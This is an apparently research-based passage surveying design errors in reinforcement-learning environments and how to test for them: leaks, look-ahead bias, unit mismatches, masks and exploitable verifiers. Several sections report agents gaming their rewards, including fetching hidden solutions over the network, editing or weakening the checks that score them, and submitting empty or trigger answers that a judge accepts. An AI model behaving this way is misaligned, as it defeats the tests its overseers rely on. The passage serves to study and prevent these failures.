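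Some leakage of this kind is hard to avoid. A specification for sorting can require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, without explaining how to sort. But for the farm, the required output is a one-line formula, so specifying it precisely more or less means writing the solution.

Leaks don't always raise the score. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gave language models hints in a text game about household chores. When a hint contained the action that completes the task, the model often tried that action first, before picking up the object it had to move, and the action had no effect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an environment has no leak. Coding environments can leak in similar ways, for instance when the agent can read a finished solution.

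### Values from the future

Environments built from historical records can leak future information through their dates. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good results or a raised forecast, and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when he matched them by publication time and traded at the next opening price.

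The profit came from headlines published after the market closed. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the closing price from 16:00, so the first version of the test bought at a price set before the news came out. Trades on these 178 headlines earned 103.0 basis points per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, and lost 8.3 when it matched them by publication time. An agent trained on the first version would be rewarded for trades that nobody could make.

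Future values can also enter observations through ordinary data processing. The review *Agentic Trading* (2026) mentions centred moving averages, which average the values on both sides of a date. A five-day centred average for Wednesday includes Thursday's and Friday's prices. Designers can prevent such mistakes by writing down the order of events. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) does this for currency trading. The agent sees prices up to the close of one period, its order executes at the opening price of the next, and its reward depends on nothing later than that second period's close.

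A language model may have information about the future even if the observation function is correct, because its training text may describe what happened next. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, points out that inspecting the code can't rule this out. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the real one was 0.69. For periods after the model's training data ended, this correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly above zero.

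### Hidden state that training may use

The answer field in the two-door example is a leak because it will be blank in deployment. If the real doors had labels that the agent could read, showing it the answer in training would be correct. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the deployed policy will observe in order to identify a leak.

Training may also use hidden information in parts that nobody deploys. Many algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the return. The critic's estimate is used to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and the designer discards the critic after training. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a humanoid robot to perform a Japanese festival dance with an actor that received 160 numbers and a critic that received 286, including privileged information from the simulator.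 The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this as normal practice, but warns against accidentally giving the deployed policy information that the robot can't measure, such as exact velocities or the simulator's terrain map.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) state the distinction formally in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. Policies may depend on the hidden states during training, but the goal is to find the best policy among those that depend only on past observations and actions.

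Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a critic given only the state can bias the actor's learning. Two agents in the same state may remember different things and therefore have different expected returns, but a critic without access to their histories gives both the same estimate.

Another common method trains a teacher with hidden information, then trains a student to copy it from ordinary observations. In the two-door example, the teacher sees the answer and always opens the correct door. The student sees only the light. When the light points left, the teacher opens the left door 80% of the time, so a student that reproduces the teacher's behaviour does the same. It is then right with probability

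0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

which is worse than always following the light. Here the repair is easy, since the student can always take its most likely action and score 0.8.

Now suppose the agent can look through a keyhole to see which door is correct, which reduces its reward by 0.05. Looking first would give a return of 0.95, but the teacher never looks because it already knows the correct door, so a student that only copies the teacher never learns to look. Cai and colleagues show that copying a teacher can miss near-optimal policies in this general way. They also prove that copying works efficiently when, roughly, the agent's history is enough to determine the hidden state.

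Similar problems arise when one copy of a language model sees the solution and teaches another copy that doesn't. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), students trained this way began to mention a "reference solution" that they could not see. Their accuracy on validation problems peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. In contrast, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted words such as "hint" and "secret information" and found no meaningful increase when it evaluated the student without the hidden information. But counting words can't detect a model that relies on missing information without mentioning it.

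### Missing variables

An observation function can make different states look alike by leaving out something important, such as the time remaining, which is easy to forget. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a task that has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts ten steps, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the last, for a total of 1. An agent that can't tell how much time is left doesn't know when to jump. Jumping immediately scores −8, and its best option is never to jump, which scores 0.

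Leaving the time remaining out of the observation can also corrupt what the agent learns about other states. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and the episode ended after three steps. Since the agent couldn't see how many steps were left, it learned a single value for each cell, averaged over the steps at which it might be there. Their formula gives a value of about 31 for a cell two moves from the larger reward. With one step left, the agent can't reach that reward and the cell's true value is 0, but the agent still moves towards it.

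Whether the observation should include the remaining time depends on the objective. In one version of a simulated hopping task, an agent that saw the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. This is sensible if only the distance within the time limit counts. If the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, showing the remaining time encourages the wrong behaviour, and the time limit should be treated as truncation. When Pardo and colleagues did this, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

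A related error makes the reward depend on something the agent can't observe. Suppose a walking robot should match a target speed, which the code draws at random between 0 and 2 metres per second in each episode. The penalty is the square of the difference between the robot's speed and the target. If the observation function omits the target, the robot does best by always walking at 1 metre per second, and its average penalty can't fall below about 0.33 however long it trains. If the robot could observe the target, the penalty could fall close to 0.

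A reward function can depend on some quantities that the agent doesn't observe without causing problems. For example, a simulator can penalise the delivery robot for damage inside a sealed parcel, and the robot can still learn to put parcels down gently even though it never sees the damage. Leaving a quantity out of the observation causes problems when the best action depends on that quantity and the agent cannot infer it.

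### Wrong units, frames and timing

An observation can contain the right quantity in the wrong form. Robot simulators often describe an orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers usually labelled w, x, y and z. According to NVIDIA's *Coordinate Frame and Rotation Conventions*, the simulators Isaac Lab and MuJoCo put w first, while the scientific library SciPy and the robotics software ROS put it last. For a robot standing upright in its starting orientation, the first convention gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Code that expects w last interprets these numbers as a half turn about the x-axis, so the robot appears upside down. The code raises no error because both readings are valid orientations.

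A neural network can often learn from scratch with a quaternion's four numbers in the wrong order, as long as the order never changes. But a reward function that uses them to check whether the robot is upright will be wrong from the start. A trained policy can also fail when it is moved to a simulator that uses a different order, and NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* tells users to reorder the quaternions in the observation. Units can differ even within one product. According to NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Conventions*, the scene description format uses degrees and the physics engine uses radians. Confusing the two changes an angle's value by a factor of about 57.

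Mismatched coordinate frames cause similar mistakes. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) reports that two pieces of software described the orientation of a robot arm's tip in frames that differed by a constant 90° rotation. The first training runs were meant to make two predictions of orientation agree, but left them 87° to 99° apart. After the correction, the gap fell to 6.7° within 1,750 training steps. The positions had matched to within a third of a millimetre all along, so checking positions alone would not have found the error.

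Networks learn more easily when their inputs have similar sizes, so designers often rescale, or normalise, the observations. This can cause errors when other code uses the rescaled values. In an electric-vehicle charging simulation audited in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026), the reward function normalised a distance that the observation code had already normalised, which made one of the reward terms about 10,000 times too small.

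Running functions in the wrong order can also cause errors. In the published environment AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. One mode moves the goal each time the robot reaches it. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* record that the code moved the goal before it calculated the reward, so the reward was always zero, even when the robot succeeded. The maintainers corrected this in 2023.

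Simulated observations may also be too accurate. Shehata's dancing robot estimates its own position, and this estimate drifts on the real machine. Standard training adds random noise that averages out to zero, which teaches the policy to rely on the estimate. In the real world, the robot followed a false position estimate and fell. Shehata then trained a version with drift in its observations. This version had a lower final training reward, 35.4 instead of 40.3, but was the first to dance for a sustained period without a safety rope. The test covers only one robot and one dance.

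### Wrong indices, scales and limits

A learning agent usually outputs numbers, and the action function turns them into actions. If the delivery robot's code swaps "left" and "right", an agent that learns from scratch will learn the swapped meanings. A language model already knows what "left" means, so if its instructions say "left" and the action moves it right, it must first unlearn the word's usual meaning.

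Other index errors make the task impossible. The delivery robot has six actions, numbered 0 to 5, and "put down" is the last. If the designer tells the learning algorithm that there are only five actions, the robot can never put down the parcel.

A mapping that is correct in training can also fail when the policy is used elsewhere. NVIDIA's transfer guide warns that the newer simulator numbers a robot's joints breadth-first, so the joints nearest the body on every limb come before any joints farther out. In that simulator, a policy trained with joints numbered limb by limb would send commands meant for a knee to the hip of another leg.

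Scaling determines how far a given output moves the machine. If an output of 1 is meant to turn a wheel by 30 degrees but the motor takes commands in radians, a command of 30 will call for almost five full turns. On physical robots, an output's effect can also depend on a separate controller. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy sets target joint positions 50 times per second, while a controller pushes the joints towards those targets 500 times per second. The same output has a different effect if the controller is stiffer or the timing changes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that a mismatch here can dominate a robot's behaviour even when its perception and its model of the physics are perfect.

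Shehata ran into such a mismatch. The training software randomized physical settings to make the policy robust, and some of the random values ended up in the file exported to the robot, which read its joint stiffness and starting pose from there. The policy itself was intact and worked well in simulation, but the real robot trembled, veered and fell without any error message. Each new export made it unstable in a different way.

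Clipping, which replaces outputs outside the permitted range with the nearest limit, can stop learning. Suppose the action function limits a steering command to between −1 and 1, and the agent's outputs vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nearly every output then becomes 1, so the agent can't learn from the reward whether to steer less, and it may keep steering as far as it can in one direction.

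### Masks that remove a needed action

In many tasks, some actions, such as walking into a wall, are invalid at certain moments. A mask marks which actions are currently allowed, and the agent chooses only among those. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) justifies this practice theoretically and shows that it becomes more important as the number of invalid actions grows.

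A mask that is too strict can make success impossible. Suppose the designer wants the delivery robot to put its parcel down only at the door, and allows "put down" only when `delivered(state)` is true. That function returns true only after the robot has put the parcel down, so the action is never available. More training or exploration won't help, because the agent can never choose a masked action.

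If the mask is too loose, the agent may at least learn which actions are useless. However, *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that punishing an agent for invalid actions in the states it visits can also make it less likely to choose those actions where they are valid. The delivery robot might try "pick up" in many empty cells and learn to avoid it. Because one network chooses actions for all cells, the probability of "pick up" also falls in cells the robot has not yet visited, including the one with the parcel.

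A mask can also have the wrong format. The charging simulation produced a list of available stations, but the algorithm required a yes or no for each station, so the program crashed as soon as one station was full. Testing the connection between the environment and the training algorithm can catch such errors early.

### Permission to change the score

Some action functions let the agent alter whatever determines its reward. The delivery robot can't do this because it can only move itself and the parcel, but a language model that edits files may be able to edit the tests used to score it.

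In Tan's environment, the model's answer was placed in the same file as the specification, or contract, that the verifier checked. A model could therefore pass by weakening the contract instead of writing a correct program. Tan's reward function gave no reward if the conditions in the finished file differed from the originals. It also rejected certain statements that tell the verifier to skip a proof or accept a false assumption. Tan counts an answer as a strict success only if it verifies, leaves the contract unchanged and contains no forbidden statements.

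Such checks look for misuse of the permission instead of removing it, so they fail if the designer overlooks a way of misusing it. In later experiments in the same thesis, the model returned separate pieces of code, and the environment inserted each into a region of the file that the model was supposed to edit. This format keeps the contract out of the model's answer, but the environment must still check for forbidden statements because a model could write them inside an editable region. The format also does not help when the original contract is too weak. One of the five logged tasks required only that the result not be negative, and the model passed by always returning zero.

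## How common are these errors, and why do designers miss them?

Estimates of how often designers make these mistakes come from a laboratory study, bug reports, a review of published papers and the logs of a large training run. None of these is based on a random sample of environments, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design a reward function. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Each was paid $40, plus another $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

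The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it has to go to the water to drink. The intended objective is for the agent to be not hungry on as many of the 200 steps as possible.

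A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest correct one gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. All but one participant still added shaping.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted function and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the simple function. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The paper's headline figure, that 53% of the experts wrote invalid reward functions, comes from this harder layout.

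Participants made these errors mainly because they rated each situation on its own and forgot that rewards add up. One participant chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. Being neither hungry nor thirsty has the highest reward, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

In the hardest layout of the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step, ignoring the occasional thirsty step. If it instead reaches the food without getting thirsty, it earns 1 per step for about ten steps until thirst sets in, a gain of about 7 over staying at the water. It must then walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step, 1.3 less than it would earn at the water, so it loses 11.7 over the nine steps. On about 60% of trips, it also gets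 thirsty before reaching the food.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that situation. The function worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

Testing the function did not reliably reveal the problem. The program put food and water in new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and a third of the possible placements were in opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

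The study also looked for overfitting, meaning here a reward function that suits one algorithm and its settings but works badly with others. Booth and colleagues focused on the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. They trained new agents on every function these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded function clearly beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm. In one extreme case, the discarded function kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the submitted one kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

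This definition of overfitting is broad, because a function that wins under two algorithms and loses under the third still counts as overfitted. The comparison also left out the settings that participants had chosen, so it doesn't show that the submitted functions were better under them.

Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment without participants, in which Booth and colleagues scored 5,196 reward functions for the same task with one algorithm at several discount factors and learning rates. The functions' rankings at different settings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. Chance probably lowers these figures somewhat, because each function had only ten runs. But when the researchers gave one function 1,000 more runs, the agent still spent about 94,000 steps not hungry over training at a discount factor of 0.8,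 compared with about 13,000 at 0.99.

Most designers adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, which partly fits the function to their current settings. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function, as had all the driving researchers Knox and colleagues asked.

The study establishes that people trained in the field can get a very small reward function wrong without noticing, but the 53% figure is not an estimate of how many real projects contain an invalid one. Participants had only an hour to work on a toy task, but they were given a precise statement of the objective and had only four numbers to choose. Real designers usually have more time and far more to specify, including the observation and action functions, which the study supplied.

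### Faults that developers reported

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) collected 329 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and 432 closed GitHub issues. The GitHub issues came from four libraries that were popular at the time, including OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. The researchers read all 761 items and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left 47 bugs. From these they identified 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning and sorted them into 11 kinds.

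Three of the 11 kinds concern the program's interaction with the environment: failing to advance it by a step, missing the end of an episode, and failing to reset it properly. Six concern exploration or updating neural networks, and two concern the network's output layer. None of the 11 covers a badly designed reward function or a faulty observation function.

That is mostly because of how Nikanjam and colleagues defined a fault. When they asked practitioners to check their list, three of the 19 who replied brought up how the designer formulates the problem, including the reward function. The researchers set these comments aside as not directly related to faults in programs. They also excluded ordinary programming mistakes, which would probably rule out an error like a delivery robot's reward function testing the old state instead of the new one.

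Requiring an accepted answer also excluded 1,743 of the 2,072 Stack Overflow posts that the search returned. Nikanjam and colleagues read a random sample of 207 of these posts and found that 27% asked about building a system from scratch or applying reinforcement learning to a particular problem, such as a vehicle seeking a target. They note that such questions have no definite answer, but these are the posts where one would expect people to ask what to reward and what the agent should observe.

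Of the 19 practitioners, 37% had encountered a missing step, 58% a missed ending and 63% a bad reset, compared with 89% for missing exploration. These figures give only a rough idea of how familiar the three environment faults are, because just 9% of the 210 people invited answered.

A second taxonomy, *PRL a Mutation Testing Pipeline for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also collects real faults by searching code repositories. It is meant for mutation testing, in which a tester inserts small faults into a program to check whether the tests detect them. Mutation testing needs faults that resemble real ones, and how often each kind occurs matters less.

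Collections like these include only problems that somebody noticed and described in public. A designer whose agent earns a steadily rising return from the wrong reward function has no reason to ask for help. The collections are useful as lists of faults that occur, but they probably undercount silent errors and can't be used to estimate the share of environments that contain one.

### What published papers reveal

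A review of papers can find problems that nobody reported. McFadden and colleagues reviewed research on reinforcement learning in computer security, starting with 1,603 papers and keeping those that had appeared in a highly ranked venue or averaged more than ten citations a year. Further screening left 66 papers from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers independently rated each paper for 11 pitfalls. They agreed on 81.5% of the ratings, and when the evidence was ambiguous they chose the less severe rating.

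Three of the pitfalls concern the design of the environment.

| Problem | Clearly present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | 4 (6%) | 35 (53%) | 27 (41%) |
| Incorrect modelling | 17 (26%) | 6 (9%) | 43 (65%) |
| Unhandled partial observability | 20 (30%) | 20 (30%) | 26 (39%) |

Incomplete specification means a paper leaves the states, actions, rewards or transitions unclear. The code may still be correct, but readers can't check it against the description. The state description was unclear in 22 papers and the reward function in 10.

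Incorrect modelling means the environment doesn't match the security task. For example, some designers turn a series of separate classifications into one long episode, although the decision about one file has no effect on which file comes next. An agent can then learn nonexistent connections between files.

The third problem is that the designer treats the agent's partial information as complete. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledge this problem but do nothing about it.

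The review also suggests why good results can hide a bad design. In 33 of the 66 papers, the researchers did not fully show that an improvement came from the learned policy rather than from information or abilities that the designer had built into the environment. If the action function performs most of the task itself, almost any policy can look good, and comparing the trained agent with one that acts at random would reveal this. In 38 papers, the researchers gave no sign of training more than one agent, which makes it hard to tell a flawed design from an unlucky run.

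These percentages describe prominent papers in one field, security. Attackers conceal what they do, so partial observability is probably a bigger problem there than in many other applications. Resolving doubtful cases in a paper's favour lowers the percentages, and any coding errors that the papers don't reveal would make the true number of faulty environments higher still.

### Errors that appeared during training

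Environments for training language model agents are often more complicated than a grid or a simulated network, because the agent can run programs, read files and submit work for grading. The *Avalon-M1* training run provides an unusually detailed record of errors in such environments. Its developers trained groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

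The developers audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They looked for events that should never happen, such as an episode with two final results, and for sessions that ended in a crash. They searched the agents' commands for attempts to read grading files. They also checked whether many sessions had ended on exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work to see what it did.

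The table gives the number of repositories in which they fixed each kind of error. A repository can appear in several rows.

| Kind of error | What went wrong | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback, metadata or error messages contained the answer, the grading criteria or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Lost sessions | Memory limits, stalled servers or similar failures ended the attempt | 49 |
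| Repeat submissions | The environment graded new answers after the final one | 48 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | The reference was wrong, units were mixed up, or nobody could pass | 34 |
| Premature endings | An input that earned no grade ended the episode | 24 |
| Interference | Agents working at the same time disturbed each other's files or grading | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | The environment blocked honest work or did not show its result | 23 |
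| Constant answers | The same response to every input earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegated work | The agent's program used an existing tool for work it was supposed to do itself | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | A finished solution lay within the agent's reach | 14 |
| Reward design | For example, reward grew with the number of tool calls, or passive play scored as well as active play | 11 |
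| Language model graders | The grader timed out or gave no verdict | 11 |

The remaining two kinds each affected three repositories or fewer.

The environment's own replies leaked the answer in just over half of the 114 repositories. A designer can easily overlook these leaks because the task description looks fine and the answer appears only later, for example in the message after a failed attempt. Public collections of programming tasks had similar problems. One returned the names of hidden tests after failed submissions, and another left the finished implementation accessible in 519 of its 2,698 tasks. Other collections contained broken tasks, including some with empty problem statements and 982 that lacked a program they needed.

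The developers had audited the environments before launch, but they first discovered many kinds of error in the agents' behaviour rather than in the code. Some faults occur only when all the parts run together. In one family of environments, a barrier meant to isolate the agent's program during grading could not start on the platform in use, and the grader ran the program without it and without reporting an error. A reviewer reading the grading code would have seen the barrier and assumed that it worked.

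Other errors appear only after an earlier one is fixed. When the developers removed finished solutions from a code project's history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions obtained them over the network instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Designers may also guard against one bad strategy and overlook another. A cryptography environment asked for a program that tells valid inputs from invalid ones, and it multiplied the success rates on the two groups. A program that calls everything valid scores 1 × 0 = 0, so the formula seems to rule out guessing. But a program that tosses a coin for each input scores

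0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The developers estimated that such a program would have earned about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partly working reference implementation. They fixed scoring errors of this kind with measures such as Youden's index, which adds the two success rates and subtracts 1, so that the constant answer and the coin toss both score 0.

Crashes can also distort training. If a failed server returns a score of zero, the learning algorithm treats that zero as a real result. If long calculations overload the server more often than short ones, the agent will learn to avoid long calculations, even where the task requires them.

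If every environment had its own repository, 114 out of 147 would mean that 78% of environments needed at least one fix. Even then, 78% would not be the share with a faulty reward, observation or action function, because the fixes also cover server failures and other technical faults. The 48 environments counted for repeat submissions are those that adopted a corrected version of a shared library, and agents may not have exploited the fault in all of them. The 305 fixes exclude errors that the developers removed before launch, so the share that the first audits missed can't be calculated from them. The audits during training could find only faults that these agents triggered or that the developers thought to search for.

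### Why exploitable errors do more harm than random ones

Counting errors gives the same weight to a verifier that makes occasional random mistakes and one that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) compared 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

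Take random errors first. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong attempts and rejects a share b of correct ones, with no pattern to its mistakes. A correct attempt then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b,

which is Youden's index again. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, J is 0.7. Since an attempt gains ground only if it beats the average reward, this difference is what drives learning. The model still learns to answer correctly, only more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

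In one of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

Two verifiers can each accept 2% of a model's wrong answers before training. One accepts wrong answers at random. The other accepts every wrong answer in an unusual format, which the model uses for 2% of its wrong answers. An audit that measures only the error rate would rate the two verifiers equally.

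Suppose one verifier accepts a random 2% of wrong answers, and another accepts only the wrong answers in an unusual format, which 2% of them initially use. If the model solves 10% of the problems, its average reward is about 0.12 under either verifier. Under the first, wrong answers receive 0.02 on average whatever their format, so the model can increase its average reward only by solving more problems. Under the second, a wrong answer in the unusual format always receives 1, the same reward as a correct one. Training therefore makes that format more common, and the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts can rise from 2% towards 100% without any change to the verifier.

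Experiments show the same effect. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word reduced the success rate after training from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, which used a language model to judge answers to mathematics problems, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

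The arithmetic experiment also suggests when such an error is harmless. The loss was larger when the model already produced the trigger more often and when the trigger earned more extra reward. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little reward. The effect of frequency agrees with the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which a wrong reward makes almost no difference if the model hardly ever produces the output that receives it.

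Some errors follow a pattern that the policy can't exploit. The weak Python tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points. Wrong reference answers did more damage when they matched the model's own typical mistakes. They lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

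Models can also learn to work around a verifier that rejects correct answers. When one verifier rejected answers in English, the model began answering in Chinese. In such a case, the measured error rate would fall even though nobody had fixed the verifier.

These effects make an audit before training a poor guide to what happens later, because the policy changes and the verifier has to judge different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The study didn't involve any training, and they only hypothesize that verifiers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way.

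Published error rates are also easy to misread. In one audit of 226,000 answers that verifiers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, but this figure doesn't give the share of all correct answers that verifiers reject. In another study, an automated search found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Because the search was looking for such patches, the result shows how many test suites can be exploited. A model that is only trying to fix the bug may write such a patch much less often.

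Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used models from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. In many experiments, researchers chose which errors to insert, so the results are better evidence of how much harm an error can do than of how often it occurs. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools. *Avalon-M1* trained agents of that kind, but its developers fixed errors as they found them, so the run can't show how much damage each error would have done if left in place.

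## Which errors can be found before training without a language model?

Ordinary software tests can find many of these errors before training. The fastest take seconds, while others require searching for a solution or asking a person to rank examples of behaviour.

### Assertions and scripted policies

A smoke test runs the environment for a few episodes with random actions to see whether it crashes. Designers can add assertions, which stop the program if a condition fails. For the delivery robot, an assertion might require every reward to lie between −0.1 and 9.9. Assertions find missing values, arrays of the wrong shape and impossible magnitudes, but not wrong values that are still possible. For example, the assertion never fails if the reward function tests `delivered(old)` instead of `delivered(new)`, because every reward is then −0.1 or 0.9.

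A scripted policy can find that error. It is a fixed sequence of actions whose correct score the designer works out by hand. Suppose the parcel lies two cells to the right of the robot's starting cell. The script moves right twice, picks up the parcel, makes six moves to the door and puts it down. That takes ten steps, so the rewards should add up to

10 × (−0.1) + 1 + 10 = 10.

With `delivered(old)`, the total is 0. The script also fails if the environment has five actions instead of six, or if a mask never allows "put down".

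Designers can find some errors by scripting bad behaviour. If the robot walks to the parcel and then repeatedly picks it up and puts it down until the 50 steps run out, it earns 24 pickup bonuses and loses 5 to step penalties, for a total of 19. That is nearly twice the score for delivering the parcel, so the designer can tell without training an agent that the bonus is unsafe.

A script can also test for leaks if it uses only the part of the observation that looks suspicious. The keyword heuristic in Sagtani and Garg's debugging environment was such a test. But a script that reads the simulator's state directly bypasses the observation function, so it can't find errors there. The expected score must also come from the task description, because a score copied from a run of the code will match even if the code is wrong.

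*Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to the AgileRL software library, tests the learning algorithm on problems with known answers. The library includes tiny "probe" environments, and in the simplest one the agent always gets the same observation and a reward of 1. An algorithm that can't learn this value is faulty. If the algorithm passes all the probes but still fails on the designer's task, an error in the environment becomes more likely.

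One probe for language models shows a digit d, and the correct answer is (d mod 3) + 1. The model earns 1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in its text and −1 otherwise. The guide suggests a quick check that submits the correct answer and prints the reward. This check would not reveal that text mentioning several digits can also earn the reward, so the designer needs to submit wrong answers too.

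### Reward test suites and missing inputs

Each test in a reward test suite gives the reward function an attempt and compares the result with the number that the attempt should earn. The tests run quickly because they don't need the rest of the environment, but they therefore have to supply the inputs themselves.

Suppose the designer adds a penalty for broken parcels. The reward function reads a field called `damage` and treats a missing field as no damage. The tests set `damage` directly and confirm that the penalty applies. If the simulator never fills in that field, the penalty is always zero in training, even though every test passes. To find this error, the designer has to run the complete environment with a script that breaks a parcel, and check that every reward term is nonzero when it should be.

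Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe a similar mismatch between scoring code and its real input. They trained language models to reason in Greek, and their code separated a model's reasoning from its answer only when they had switched reasoning on. One model wrote out its reasoning on all 1,000 questions even with reasoning switched off, so the code scored text that still included the reasoning.

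In another of the researchers' tests, a language model judged whether short texts were grammatical Greek. One trained model began its texts with a formatting marker, which the judge treated as bad grammar. The trained model scored 23 out of 58 with the marker and 40 after the researchers removed it. They used these scores to evaluate models, but the same mistakes in a reward function would have affected what the models learned.

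### Five silent errors in a charging simulator

The electric-vehicle simulation that normalised a distance twice contained four other silent errors. Moumni and colleagues had built it to compare how well five agents, three of which learned, assigned vehicles to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. With all five errors present, the simulation ran normally and produced plausible results tables.

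One error made the code count the same rejected vehicle repeatedly. For every second that a vehicle remained without a station, the code recorded a new rejection and a new penalty. In one configuration, the log showed an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although each episode had only 75 vehicles. The four non-random agents averaged 94 to 103 rejections per vehicle in Rabat and 9 to 13 in Tangier. The repeated penalties also filled the learning agents' training data with near-copies of the same event.

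The double normalisation affected the two agents that used neural networks, and only in the reward at the end of a charging trip. The third learning agent received the distance in metres, so its penalty for detours worked. The agents therefore had different objectives in a comparison that was supposed to test their learning algorithms.

Another error spoiled a comparison between an old reward function and a corrected one. The correction included a limit that kept rewards between −2 and 1, but the code also applied this limit to the old function. Moumni and colleagues did not measure how much this changed the results.

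The project's documentation listed 17 inputs to the neural networks, but the code supplied only 13. The missing four described the power of the charging stations. The researchers compared networks trained with 13 and 17 inputs on the same 499 situations, and the two versions chose different actions in about one in six. Waiting times, completed charges and the other final results did not differ significantly.

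The last error was that the simulator used one stream of random numbers for both the agents and the station breakdowns. Researchers often run two agents with the same random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, so that both face the same conditions. In this simulator, some agents drew up to 64 numbers per learning step and others only one, so agents with the same seed soon faced different breakdowns.

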